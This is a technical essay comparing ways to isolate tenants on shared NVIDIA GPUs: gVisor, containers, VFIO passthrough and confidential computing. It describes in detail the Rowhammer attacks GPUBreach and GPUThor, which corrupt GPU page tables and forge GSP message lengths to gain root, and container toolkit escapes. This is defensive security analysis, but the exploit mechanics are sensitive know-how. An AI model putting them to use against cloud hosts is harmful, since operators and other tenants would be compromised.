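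gVisor goes further than a container because it withholds many other kernel facilities as well. Memory errors are often of little use to an attacker unless they can control what the kernel puts in the affected memory. A container tenant can look for help in most of the Linux kernel, including its pipes, sockets and file systems. In gVisor, the Sentry implements these in its own memory, where they have much less influence on the host kernel's. gVisor can't withhold the facilities of the NVIDIA driver itself.

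gVisor has to forward the request with the null pointer error, because even the minimal CUDA program used it. But the error occurred only with memory that belonged to no GPU, and none of the 13 object classes that the minimal program created was for such memory. Unless someone had since added the class for such memory to nvproxy's list, gVisor would have refused to create the object, and the tenant couldn't have triggered the error. A seccomp filter could not have made this distinction, because it can't read the structure that contains the class.

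If the class was on the list, the tenant could still have crashed the driver. The Sentry makes the call to the host, so Linux would have killed one of the Sentry's threads instead of the tenant's. But the driver's locks would have stayed locked, stalling other tenants as before.

### Is it worth running?

gVisor is a good defense against an attacker who wasn't expecting it. Perot notes that most AI models available online in 2023 came in Python's Pickle format, which can run arbitrary code when a program loads the file. Malicious code in such a model will probably look for files to steal, or try a known Linux exploit, before it tries the GPU driver. gVisor can keep the code away from the host's files and most of the host kernel. It usually slows GPU programs only slightly, because they exchange most of their data with the GPU through shared memory, where gVisor adds no overhead.

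gVisor also helps against someone who does attack the driver. They have fewer requests to work with, can't change a structure while the driver is reading it, and have fewer kernel facilities for turning a memory error into control of the host. A tenant who is root inside the sandbox also gains nothing from it in the driver's eyes. The requests come from the Sentry, which has few privileges on the host, so flaws that need a privileged user, such as CVE-2026-24198, should be out of reach.

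A valid request can still trigger a bug. Zou and colleagues found 11 flaws by calling NVIDIA's own libraries, and gVisor can probably block only those in code that CUDA doesn't need. Palmiotti and Lovejoy used a race condition, and gVisor's copying doesn't stop two threads from sending valid requests at the same time. gVisor also doesn't help with most permission flaws, because a tenant's request for access that the driver should refuse may look the same as a legitimate one.

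gVisor's *Security Model* criticizes older sandboxes that inspect a program's system calls and let the approved ones through, because an approved call may itself be vulnerable. nvproxy has the same weakness wherever it forwards a request, although it copies the data first.

According to gVisor's introduction, an attacker must exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code, to escape. That holds for ordinary system calls. But if the flaw is in the driver and can be reached through a request that gVisor forwards, that one flaw may be enough, because the Sentry passes the request to the driver. If gVisor refuses the request, the attacker has to take over the Sentry first.

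Nobody seems to have measured how many driver flaws a sandbox above the driver can block. gVisor's developers wrote in 2023 that they couldn't tell how many NVIDIA CVEs their filtering could stop, because NVIDIA published too little about them. Google Cloud says only that gVisor "doesn't mitigate all NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities" but still protects against flaws in the Linux kernel. On Google's service, the kernel that gVisor protects belongs to a virtual machine, so an escape through the driver would not by itself reach the physical server.

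The version check ensures that gVisor uses the right layout for each structure, but it also means operators can't install a new driver until gVisor supports it. Google supports only the latest and the default driver version for each release of its service. When NVIDIA publishes an urgent fix, operators may have to wait for a gVisor update, and their hosts remain vulnerable to a publicly known flaw while they wait.

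gVisor's own record of CVEs can't show how well this works in practice. According to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, the project assigns a CVE only if the problem is specific to gVisor. Its example is a tenant who escapes through a flaw in Linux's network code after someone has configured gVisor to use the host's network, which counts as a flaw in Linux. By the same reasoning, an escape through a forwarded GPU request would count against NVIDIA, even if the tenant had been inside gVisor the whole time.

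## Can a compromised GPU attack the driver?

System-call filters and gVisor's allow-list check what a tenant sends to the driver. But the driver also reads data that the GPU writes directly into the host's main memory. No system call carries this data, so neither check can inspect it. GPUBreach (Lin et al.) showed that an ordinary CUDA program can use this route to become root on the host, even when an IOMMU limits which memory the GPU can access.

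### What the driver reads from the GPU

The driver allocates buffers in main memory that the GPU can write to by *direct memory access* (DMA), without going through the CPU. The GSP writes its messages to one of these buffers. The GPU's memory management unit records page faults in another, and the UVM module reads those records to determine which pages to move.

In normal use, only these privileged parts of the GPU write to the buffers, and the driver depends on that. Lin and colleagues searched the code by hand and found dozens of places where the driver uses a value from the GPU as a length, loop limit or array index without checking it. NVIDIA wrote some checks for the page-fault records, but only for debugging, and released drivers don't include them.

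The shortcut is safe only if tenants can never write to the buffers. The GPU's page tables prevent such writes, and the driver keeps those tables in the GPU's own memory.

### Flipping bits in the page tables

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Opening one row repeatedly makes charge leak from the rows beside it, until some of their bits change value. This effect, called *Rowhammer*, lets a program alter memory it has no permission to write, just by accessing its own memory very quickly.

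Researchers have studied Rowhammer in CPU memory since 2014. *GPUHammer* (2025), by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU. According to The Hacker News (2026), these flips could cut a machine-learning model's accuracy by up to 80%. GPUHammer corrupted whatever data was stored where the bits flipped, whereas GPUBreach targets page tables.

A page-table entry gives the physical address of one page. If a bit in that address flips, the entry points to a different page. If that page holds another of the program's page tables, the program can edit the table as if it were ordinary data and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory.

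This only works if both tables are in the right places. The driver puts page tables in 2 MB regions. The first region is well away from tenants' data, but when it fills up, the driver takes the next one from the same pool of memory as the data. Filling a region with entries for ordinary 2 MB pages would take about 256 GB of data, over five times what the card holds. UVM can produce smaller pages, which need more entries for the same amount of data, so about 1 GB is enough. With UVM, an attacker can also detect when a new region appears, because the driver has to move something out of a full GPU to make room, which causes a measurable delay.

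The driver therefore placed page tables where a tenant could predict their position and reach the neighbouring rows. Lin and colleagues learned this by modifying NVIDIA's published source to print the tables' locations, so the 2022 release made their work easier.

The researchers searched six banks, which are separate blocks of rows in a memory chip, for about 21 hours. They found 34 bits that would flip, nine of them in useful positions. After that, the program needed an average of 17 seconds to take over the GPU's memory. The 20-second figure in news reports does not include the search time.

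At this point every tenant on the GPU has lost its isolation. Lin and colleagues recovered a private key from NVIDIA's cuPQC cryptography library in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. They also changed one instruction in another NVIDIA library in GPU memory, which cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1%. Model owners can check their weights for tampering but normally can't see the library code on the GPU.

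### From GPU memory to root on the host

GPU page-table entries can also point to main memory, so a program that can edit its own entries can reach host memory. Without an IOMMU, it can reach all of main memory and needs no flaw in the driver. Even with an IOMMU, it can reach the buffers that the driver shares with the GPU.

Lin and colleagues used the buffer that holds GSP messages. A long message occupies several slots, and the first slot records how many. The driver copies that many slots into a private buffer of fixed size without checking that they will fit. If the number is too large, the driver writes past the end of that buffer and overwrites a structure containing pointers it is about to use. An attacker who forges both the number and the data can make the driver write a value to any kernel address. The researchers used this to change the recorded owner of their process to root.

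The driver checks each message's checksum and sequence number. These checks catch damaged or missing messages, but anyone who can read the queue can work out both values, so they don't prove that the GSP wrote the message.

The attack leaves the message queue corrupted. Lin and colleagues then deliberately crashed the driver to keep it from processing the remaining bad data and bringing down the kernel. The GPU stops working until someone resets it, which other tenants would notice, but by then the attacker already has root.

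### Why the IOMMU doesn't help

An IOMMU checks which pages a device accesses, but not what the device writes there. It also can't distinguish the GSP's writes from those of a tenant's code running elsewhere on the same GPU. The GPU needs access to the driver's buffers to report anything. The researchers told The Hacker News that their attack writes to memory "that the IOMMU permits (the GPU driver's own buffers)".

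The IOMMU kept the GPU out of the rest of the kernel's memory, but the driver wrote past the end of the private buffer. The driver runs on the CPU, and an IOMMU doesn't check the CPU's memory accesses.

Before GPUBreach, researchers had shown that a malicious device can attack an operating system through memory the IOMMU lets it access. In Thunderclap, the best-known example, the attacker had to attach a custom device to the machine. GPUBreach needs only a program that is allowed to use the GPU, which any customer who rents a cloud GPU can run.

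### How far do the results apply?

Lin and colleagues demonstrated the full attack on one model, the RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. Error correction was off and UVM was on. They assumed the attacker could learn the kernel's addresses through a separate leak. Published methods for this exist, and Quarkslab's exploit found the kernel's address by trying every possibility.

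The step from the GPU to the host kernel is more general. It worked with driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05 and doesn't depend on the GPU model. The researchers confirmed it on a laptop RTX 3080 and on an L4, a server card, using simulated bit flips because they had found no real ones on either. Any other way of taking over a GPU, such as a flaw in the GSP firmware, might therefore let an attacker exploit the same unchecked values.

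The researchers did not test NVIDIA's confidential computing or its hardware partitioning, MIG. They say the attack doesn't apply where UVM is off, as it is in some vGPU configurations, but most operators can't turn UVM off because CUDA relies on it.

*GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown et al.) and *GeForge* (Wan, Guo et al.), both published in 2026, also gain control of the host by corrupting GPU page tables, but only with the IOMMU off. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and found most vulnerable. They could not flip bits on cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7 memory. *GeForge* produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a common gaming card, so the problem isn't confined to workstation models.

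### What happens when error correction is on?

*Error-correcting code* (ECC) memory stores extra bits with the data so that the GPU can detect and repair errors. NVIDIA recommended turning it on after the GPUHammer attack in July 2025, and at the time of GPUBreach it blocked every known attack. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with error correction built into their memory chips use it automatically. On GDDR6 cards, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

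Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then defeated ECC as well. Memory chips try to prevent Rowhammer by watching for rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshing the rows beside them. Attackers open decoy rows to hide the rows that do the damage. Earlier attacks on GPUs opened both about equally often, while GPUThor concentrates on the damaging rows and still avoids the defence. This produces far more flips:

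| Attack | Bit flips per GB on an RTX A6000, ECC off | Host control shown with IOMMU on? | Host control shown with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeForge | 18 | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Yes |

With ECC off, GPUThor cut the whole process on the A6000, including the search for useful bits, from almost 22 hours to about a minute, so an operator can no longer count on noticing a long search.

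With ECC on, protection depends on how many bits flip within a small group of data. The GPUThor experiments suggest that the A6000 protects each 16 bytes separately. Its ECC can correct one flipped bit in a group and detect two, but three flips can look like one. The GPU then changes the wrong bit and continues with corrupted data.

An attack on four banks of an A6000 with ECC on caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't repair, and one three-bit error that it wrongly treated as repairable. The three-bit error made it possible to reuse GPUBreach's attack on the driver and gain root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on. One such error is a small sample, but four banks are only about 1% of the card's memory, so a longer search would probably find more.

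The detected errors were also useful to the attacker, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop every program after it detects an error it can't repair. During that time, the attacker's code can still use the corrupted page table. This was long enough to become root with the IOMMU off, but too short for GPUBreach's method to work directly. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in positions the attack could use.

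The researchers flipped bits on four cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, but tested ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the others from a cloud provider that gave customers no way to turn ECC on. Finding suitable errors on the A6000 took about four days, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gives the impression that they became root this way on all four cards.

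In tests, GPUThor caused no bit flips on GPUs with GDDR6X or HBM, the stacked memory in most large AI servers, or on newer cards with GDDR6. Those GPUs may still be vulnerable to a different method, since earlier attacks caused very few flips on cards where GPUThor caused tens of thousands.

### Possible fixes and NVIDIA's response

The most direct fix is for the driver to treat everything the GPU writes as untrusted. Lin and colleagues suggest that the driver copy the data into a private buffer and check it there before using it, for the same reason that gVisor copies a tenant's requests. This would block the known route to the kernel and help against an attacker who controls the GPU in some other way, but it would not stop Rowhammer or protect other tenants' data on the GPU. NVIDIA would have to find and correct dozens of places in the code, and a check can't catch a false report whose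 values are all plausible.

Other fixes protect the page tables. The driver could put them in unpredictable places, or keep them away from tenants' data so that a tenant couldn't hammer the rows beside them. It could also restrict small pages, but this could make some accesses between the CPU and GPU up to 256 times slower. A more thorough method is to store a cryptographic code with each page-table entry, so that the GPU can detect any change. Future memory chips could instead count how often a program opens each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip.

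The researchers reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. They also told Google, which paid them a $600 bounty. They reported GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and The Next Web dates NVIDIA's new notice to 21 August.

OSG's advisory on GPUThor (2026) summarizes the notice. NVIDIA still recommends ECC and an IOMMU, advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets, and suggests data centre products where security matters most. It also says a correctly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the attack on the host. The IOMMU stops GDDRHammer, GeForge and the GPUThor attacks that use detected errors, so "limit" is fair, but "block" is too strong because GPUBreach and GPUThor's three-bit error both led to root with the IOMMU on.

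Monitoring also has gaps. In the GPUThor tests, the counter of corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand, and a three-bit error doesn't trigger the GPU to retire the bad memory row.

OSG warns that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. This is true of the bit flips, but an update could add the missing length check. No public source shows that NVIDIA has added it. GPUThor reused GPUBreach's attack on the driver in 2026, perhaps on an older driver version. The missing check could also be one of the 98 driver flaws in NVIDIA's September bulletin, but nothing connects them. GPUThor has no CVE number, so an operator who tracks only CVEs could miss it.

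### What would the attack gain under each barrier?

Lin and colleagues ran GPUBreach on a workstation with the driver in its host kernel. They consider containers that share a GPU equally at risk, but the conclusions below about sandboxes are inferences from where the driver runs.

| Where the tenant's program runs | Kernel that contains the driver | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Host kernel | Root on the host, as demonstrated |
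| Container | Host kernel | Control of the host kernel |
| gVisor | Host kernel | Control of the host kernel, if the attack works there |
| Virtual machine with passthrough | Guest kernel | Control of the guest kernel |

gVisor would probably not prevent the attack. Most of it consists of memory accesses and GPU code, which gVisor doesn't intercept, and the requests it does need are ordinary memory allocations. gVisor might disturb the attack's timing or make kernel addresses harder to find, but nobody appears to have tested this.

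With passthrough, the GPU writes to buffers that belong to the guest, and the driver would corrupt the guest's own kernel memory. A customer who already administers the guest would gain almost nothing from the attack unless other customers' containers run in the same guest.

In this arrangement, the host runs no NVIDIA driver for a compromised GPU to attack, and its IOMMU can confine the GPU to the guest's memory. The IOMMU therefore protects a host without the driver much better than one that runs it.

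A virtual machine does not protect the GPU hardware. On the A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused about one unrepairable error an hour, and each required a reset. GPUThor estimates that this could cause about five and a half hours of downtime a day on a cloud server. The GPU replaces a bad row with a spare after each error, but each bank has only eight spares. After the ninth error in one bank, within 18 hours of hammering, the card reported itself eligible for return as defective. A tenant with a vulnerable card could probably do the same from inside a virtual machine, and the operator would have to replace the card.

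## What changes when each tenant's virtual machine has its own driver?

Passthrough moves the NVIDIA driver from the host kernel into the tenant's own virtual machine, so a tenant who exploits the driver controls only that virtual machine. But the tenant gets direct control of a whole GPU, and the host has to rely on its hypervisor, its IOMMU and the GPU's firmware to limit what the tenant can do with it. This is a good tradeoff for most operators who run strangers' code, though passthrough costs more than containers and can fail if the server is misconfigured.

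### How the host hands over a GPU

Linux does this with *VFIO* (Virtual Function I/O), a part of the kernel that lets an ordinary program operate a device directly. Here the program is the hypervisor's process on the host. The steps below follow the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO*:

1. The host detaches the GPU from its normal driver and attaches it to a generic VFIO driver, which contains no graphics or CUDA code.
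2. The hypervisor tells VFIO which memory belongs to the guest, and VFIO programs the IOMMU so that the GPU can access only that memory.
3. The hypervisor makes the GPU's registers and memory appear inside the guest and passes on its interrupts.
4. The guest kernel detects an NVIDIA GPU and loads the NVIDIA driver, as it would on a physical machine.

The second step matters most for security. The documentation considers a device's direct access to memory by far the greatest risk to the system.

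When each tenant's virtual machine has its own driver, the tenant's ioctls, control commands and page faults go to the guest kernel. If Quarkslab's exploit worked there, it would make a process root only in the guest. Root access would still matter if several customers' containers shared that guest, so each tenant needs a separate virtual machine.

### What is left to attack

| What remains | How the tenant reaches it | What a flaw could expose |
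|---|---|---|
| The hypervisor | Runs code that the hypervisor has to handle, or uses its emulated devices | The hypervisor's process, and possibly the host |
| Emulated PCI configuration | Changes the settings that a kernel uses to find and set up a device | The hypervisor or VFIO |
| VFIO in the host kernel | Mostly through the hypervisor, which makes the requests | The host kernel |
| The IOMMU | Makes the GPU access memory | Memory of the host or other tenants |
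| The GPU's firmware and hardware | Directly from the guest kernel | The GPU, possibly after the tenant has left |

VFIO is much simpler than NVIDIA's driver. It offers the same few operations for a GPU as for a network card: describing the device, mapping its registers, handling interrupts, controlling its access to memory and resetting it. Even a minimal CUDA program requires NVIDIA's driver to handle far more kinds of request. A tenant also can't normally call VFIO directly. Some values from the guest reach VFIO through the PCI configuration, but the tenant would have to take over the hypervisor's process to send it arbitrary requests.

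Comparing total lines of code would be less useful, since hypervisors differ greatly in size and an operator who rents out virtual machines already depends on one. Passthrough adds only VFIO and the GPU to what that operator depends on, whereas the whole hypervisor is new to an operator who has only run containers.

Counts of published vulnerabilities are no better a guide to hypervisor security than to GPU driver security. Some companies pay outsiders to look for hypervisor flaws, and Microsoft (2023) offered up to $250,000 for one in Hyper-V, the hypervisor behind its Azure cloud. The large reward shows how much Azure depends on Hyper-V's isolation, but it doesn't prove that flaws are rare.

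### Paths around the IOMMU

An IOMMU can only check traffic that passes through it. Servers often connect several GPUs through one PCIe switch, which may pass messages directly between the GPUs without sending them through the IOMMU. If the GPUs belong to different tenants, one tenant might be able to read or change the other's data. A PCIe feature called Access Control Services (ACS) can force this traffic to go through the IOMMU.

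Linux places devices that it can't isolate from each other in one *IOMMU group*. VFIO lets only one owner control the whole group's access to memory, so an operator can't give two GPUs in the same group to different tenants by mistake. This also means that some servers can't be split among as many tenants as their owner would like. VFIO has another mode that works without an IOMMU, which the Linux kernel documentation labels unsafe. In that mode, passthrough doesn't protect the host's memory from writes by the GPU.

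Zhu et al. (2017) replaced the code on one of an NVIDIA GPU's auxiliary processors with a version that could read and write any of the CPU's memory. The attack bypassed the IOMMU in one of the IOMMU's modes. Newer GPUs restrict their sensitive processors to signed firmware, so an attacker would have to defeat that protection before attempting a similar attack.

NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, bypasses the PCIe bus. Fly.io, a cloud company that rents out small virtual machines on its own servers, had to consider this when it began offering GPUs. *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io* (Braun, 2025), a talk by the company's director of security, covers threats from PCIe and the design of NVIDIA's data centre GPUs. According to an AI-written summary of the talk, Braun reported that Fly.io had found NVLink cables that data centre staff had installed without authorization.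 The summary doesn't say whether the cables joined different customers' GPUs. But a cable could connect two tenants' GPUs even if the operator had configured the IOMMU perfectly, so someone has to inspect the hardware as well.

### A GPU can outlast its tenant

When a virtual machine shuts down, the host can delete its disk and memory, but the GPU goes to the next customer and may still have some of the changes the last customer made to it.

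With passthrough, a guest that could change the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card, might make the card attack the host or the next tenant. Marczykowski-Górecki discussed this risk in *GPU Security* (2024), which compared passthrough with Docker on NVIDIA GPUs from four generations, Pascal to Ada. NVIDIA has protected its GPUs against this since the Maxwell generation by reserving the most sensitive registers for signed firmware. Marczykowski-Górecki couldn't check the protection in a reasonable time because NVIDIA encrypts the firmware and doesn't document the hardware. Researchers had already broken slightly older versions of the protection, and any remaining hole in the hardware itself might be impossible to patch.

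Such an attack can also get past the IOMMU if it is timed for a restart. *Protecting against Persistently Compromised PCI Devices* (Obenour, 2024) describes an attacker who takes over a device from inside a virtual machine and waits for the host to restart. During startup, the host's firmware briefly turns the IOMMU off for compatibility, and the device can then attack the host. Obenour concludes that GPU passthrough isn't secure. The talk covers devices in general and doesn't demonstrate the attack on an NVIDIA GPU, so it is stronger evidence of a weakness in how computers start than of a known way into a cloud server.

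Large cloud companies can avoid the problem with custom circuit boards. Obenour describes boards that erase or replace a device's stored state whenever its power is cycled, and reset the device before the CPU starts. These boards make it safe to pass a device from one customer to another, but operators can't add them to existing servers, and they are expensive for anyone smaller than a cloud provider. According to the summary of Braun's talk, Fly.io used ordinary data centre hardware, and its concerns included firmware that survives a change of tenant.

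Hopper GPUs support a check that takes less work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that they can produce a signed report with measurements of their firmware and configuration, which software then compares with NVIDIA's reference values. The feature is meant to let a tenant verify a GPU before trusting it with data, but an operator might be able to run the same check between tenants. It would detect firmware that NVIDIA didn't release, but it wouldn't detect flaws in NVIDIA's own firmware.

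Data left in GPU memory is a more ordinary risk. *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon*, by the isolation company Edera, warns that GPUs don't necessarily clear memory between allocations. In a container, the host's driver decides which memory a tenant gets and can clear it first. With passthrough, the next tenant's kernel controls all the memory on the card and can search it for leftover data. The previous guest's driver may not have cleared it, because a guest can crash or an operator can stop it at any moment. The host therefore has to make sure that a reset or some other step clears the memory before it reassigns the card.

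Resets don't always work, though. CloudRift, a GPU cloud company, reported that its RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 cards sometimes stopped responding, usually after several days of use in virtual machines or while a virtual machine was starting or stopping. The company couldn't reassign a card in that state without restarting the server, which would interrupt everyone else on it. Its H100, B200 and older RTX 4090 cards didn't have the problem. A hostile tenant can deliberately cause something similar to this malfunction.

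Marczykowski-Górecki could easily make every tested GPU stop responding to the host by running code inside a guest. One host's kernel locked up and another machine froze immediately. The attack didn't need a flaw in the driver, because passthrough gives the tenant control over the hardware by design. Taking over the host is much harder with passthrough than with containers, but crashing it may be easier.

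### One flaw at three cloud companies

Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a way to escape from GPU containers and tried it at several providers, which showed how much the surrounding design matters. The flaw, CVE-2024-0132, was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit and not in the driver, but the comparison between providers also applies to driver flaws. With either kind of flaw, an attacker escapes from a container and controls the machine beneath it, and the damage then depends on what that machine can reach.

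When a container starts, the toolkit runs on the host and places NVIDIA's libraries and device files inside the container. It also works with files in the container's image, which the customer may have written. According to Wiz, the toolkit checked where certain paths led, then used them without checking again. A malicious image could redirect a path between the check and the use, making the host's entire file system appear inside the container. The container could only read these files, but it could also reach the interface that controls Docker, which was enough to take over the host.

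NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and the bypass has its own identifier, CVE-2025-23359. Version 1.17.4 of the toolkit fixed both flaws, which a driver update would not have done. Wiz also confirmed that the original flaw exposed host files to gVisor sandboxes, although taking over the host from there might require changes to the exploit. gVisor's filtering of GPU requests couldn't prevent this, because the mistake happened while the host was still preparing the container.

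Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used the flaw against more than ten cloud providers and presented three in detail, according to an AI-written summary of the talk. The results were very different:

| Service | What the researchers found after escaping | Consequence for other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Container Instances | Nothing that led to another customer | No access to their data |
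| Replicate | A password for a central database | Limited exposure, and defenders noticed |
| DigitalOcean's Paperspace | Powerful credentials for the whole cluster | Access to their models, secrets and source code |

The slides for another talk, *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025), describe a container at Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers. The machine beneath the container held the password for a Redis database that Replicate used as a queue between users and models, including private models. Someone with the password could have read prompts and the models' answers, or interfered with them. The researchers got out through a weakness in the container, but other customers were at risk because they all shared the queue.

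At Paperspace, a machine running customers' containers held powerful credentials for Kubernetes, the software that managed containers across a cluster of more than 700 machines. With those credentials, the researchers could access customers' secrets and models without breaking into each machine separately.

Azure's result is probably due to its virtual machines. Microsoft says Azure Container Instances uses hardware virtualization to separate groups of containers, so an escape would lead to a machine with no other customers on it. *Azure Container Instances Escape* (2022), an independent report on an earlier escape, also found that Azure gave each account its own machine. The available descriptions of the Wiz talk don't name the cause. Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld (2026) attribute the differences more broadly to the services' architecture and security practices. Microsoft's other rules, such as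 limiting each service's credentials to one tenant wherever possible, may also have helped.

*Finding Azurescape*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes earlier flaws in the same Azure service that would have let one customer run code in other customers' containers and steal their secrets, even though each tenant had a separate virtual machine. If the tenants shared no machine, the attack would have had to go through something else they shared, most likely the system that managed the machines. The same concern applies to NHN Cloud's compromised management tool.

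Virtual machines are therefore one of several possible explanations, and three providers are too few to tell them apart. It is also unclear whether the machines at Replicate and Paperspace were physical or virtual. If they were virtual, then putting different customers' containers in the same virtual machine gives those customers little protection from each other. A provider that gives each tenant a separate machine but leaves a master key on every machine could be no safer than Paperspace.

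The Container Toolkit has since had another serious flaw, CVE-2025-23266. The Hacker News (2025) reports that an attacker could take over the server with a three-line exploit, and that Wiz estimated the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. Wiz (2025), which sells tools for finding such flaws, called this class of vulnerability a systemic risk for AI clouds. With passthrough, the host doesn't need the toolkit. If a tenant runs containers, the toolkit runs inside the guest, and a container escape reaches only that guest.

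### What separate machines cost

Fly.io tried passthrough on a commercial scale and explained in *We Were Wrong About GPUs* (2025) why it would not expand the service. Each customer's container ran in its own virtual machine with a whole NVIDIA GPU. Fly.io's security team found the GPUs frightening, so the company limited the risk by putting them on dedicated servers, away from its other customers. These sat idle much more than its ordinary servers. Fly.io also paid Atredis and Tetrel for large security reviews of the design, which were expensive and took time.

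Fly.io's wish to keep start-up fast made GPU passthrough harder to support. Its virtual machines normally start in milliseconds on a very small hypervisor called Firecracker. For GPUs, it switched to Cloud Hypervisor, a similar program that supports passthrough. NVIDIA's software is mostly designed for larger hypervisors, such as QEMU. Fly.io believed it could have made everything work with QEMU, but not with the start-up time it wanted. NVIDIA recommended running GPU jobs on an ordinary Kubernetes cluster. That would have been the easiest way to sell GPUs, but customers would have shared one Linux kernel containing the driver, and any of them could have attacked it.

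Sharing a GPU among virtual machines was harder still, but giving a whole one to a customer who needs a tenth of it is wasteful. Fly.io spent months trying to make NVIDIA's host drivers divide a GPU on Cloud Hypervisor, and at one point edited the closed driver files so that the drivers would treat Cloud Hypervisor as QEMU. It never succeeded, so it couldn't offer developers a cheap slice of a GPU.

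Moving the driver into the guest also creates maintenance work. Fly.io had to change its system to start each virtual machine with the right NVIDIA driver, because customers' containers normally supplied almost all of the machine's files. According to Virtuozzo's *Configuring GPU passthrough*, a guide to one commercial cloud product, virtual machines with a physical GPU can't move to another server while running. An operator of such a system therefore has to stop customers' GPU virtual machines before restarting a server to fix the hypervisor.

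Fly.io attributes the service's failure to what customers wanted, not to passthrough. It concluded that most software developers wanted access to a language model, not a GPU, while customers with serious AI work wanted far more GPUs than it offered. Fly.io thought the product would have struggled whatever the company did, and was glad it hadn't weakened its isolation to support the product.

### How strong are the replies?

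Edera argues that operators should treat the NVIDIA driver as untrusted code and move it out of the host kernel. The company sells software that does this, so it has a commercial reason to overstate the danger. Its article also wrongly describes NVIDIA's kernel modules as closed source, four years after NVIDIA first published their source code. But evidence from people who don't sell such software supports its main point. Palmiotti and Lovejoy escaped from a container through the driver, and Lin and colleagues used it to become root on a host.

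Unlike plain passthrough, Edera's design keeps the NVIDIA driver out of the tenant's virtual machine and runs it in a second one, which receives the tenant's GPU requests. A tenant who exploits the driver takes over the second machine but not the host. The article doesn't emphasize that the tenant also starts without control of the whole GPU, and would have to exploit the driver before trying to freeze the card or alter its firmware. The tenant's requests still reach the driver, so the design limits the damage from driver flaws but doesn't stop tenants from exploiting them. After such an attack, other tenants' safety depends on whether they share that driver machine.

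Edera acknowledges that its product can't prevent attacks through the GPU's firmware, leaks through the GPU's caches and timing, or traffic that GPUs send directly to network cards. Edera also says no hypervisor can contain compromised firmware. That is too pessimistic while the host is running, because a correctly configured IOMMU still limits the memory the GPU can access. The attack Obenour describes, which happens during a restart, is harder to stop.

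How much the slower start and the loss of GPU sharing matter depends on the tenant's workload. Someone who trains a model on whole GPUs for a week loses little from a slower start and wouldn't share a card anyway. Both are a problem for a service that runs a small model for two seconds whenever a user clicks a button. It could keep virtual machines ready in advance, but would then pay for idle GPUs.

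Marczykowski-Górecki notes that NVIDIA fully supports GPUs in containers and will almost certainly fix driver flaws there, but officially supports passthrough only with certain data centre cards, an approved hypervisor and an extra licence. An operator with gaming cards may find a serious flaw in passthrough and never receive a fix.

Even so, Marczykowski-Górecki recommends passthrough where possible, but stresses that neither passthrough nor Docker guarantees security. The suggested arrangement keeps the guest's kernel and driver under the operator's control and confines the tenant's program again inside the guest. A tenant would then need a driver flaw to reach the hardware and another flaw to get from there to the host. This only suits operators who run their customers' programs for them, because customers who rent a whole virtual machine usually expect to administer it.

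### Moving part of the driver into the program

*Glider* (Amiri Sani, Zhong and Wallach, 2014) moves part of the driver out of the host kernel without using a virtual machine. That part becomes a library inside each program that uses the GPU. The kernel keeps the code that controls which program may use which memory and when. The library handles tasks like organizing buffers and preparing commands, and a hostile program gains nothing by attacking its own library.

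Glider was built from the existing Linux drivers for two GPUs:

| GPU | Reduction in trusted code | Reduction in attack surface |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Radeon HD 6450 | About 35% | About 84% |
| Intel Ivy Bridge | About 38% | About 90% |

The attack surface shrank much more than the code because the part of the driver left in the kernel accepts far fewer kinds of request. Glider ran at least as fast as the original drivers, and slightly faster for programs that called the driver often, since those calls no longer entered the kernel. Its drawbacks include slower program start-up and coarser sharing of GPU memory.

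The design works only if the hardware can keep programs apart without the driver's help. The hardware must restrict each program's memory accesses, the registers programs use must not affect isolation, and the kernel must be able to tell which program an interrupt belongs to. Amiri Sani and colleagues thought GPUs often met these conditions, but they didn't build a version for NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's driver already works partly like this, because programs write their commands straight to the GPU. The kernel modules still manage objects, memory and page tables, and many of the known flaws are in that code. If Glider's 35% reduction applied to a driver of more than a million lines, about 650,000 would remain in the kernel. The 35% comes from much smaller and older drivers, though, so the reduction for NVIDIA's could be quite different. NVIDIA would also have to do most of the work, or at least document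 enough of its hardware for someone else to do it.

### Confidential computing protects the tenant

An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from the tenant. A *confidential virtual machine* also protects the tenant from the host by encrypting the tenant's memory, so that the host's administrators, or someone who has broken into the host, can't read it. NVIDIA extended this protection, known as confidential computing, to GPUs with its Hopper generation.

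*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* examines the system on an H100 passed through to a confidential virtual machine. In this design, the host and its hypervisor are possible attackers, while the guest is trusted and has full privileges to configure the GPU. The design does not guarantee that the machine will stay available. The encryption is not meant to protect the host from a malicious tenant, so the host has only the protection that passthrough already gave it.

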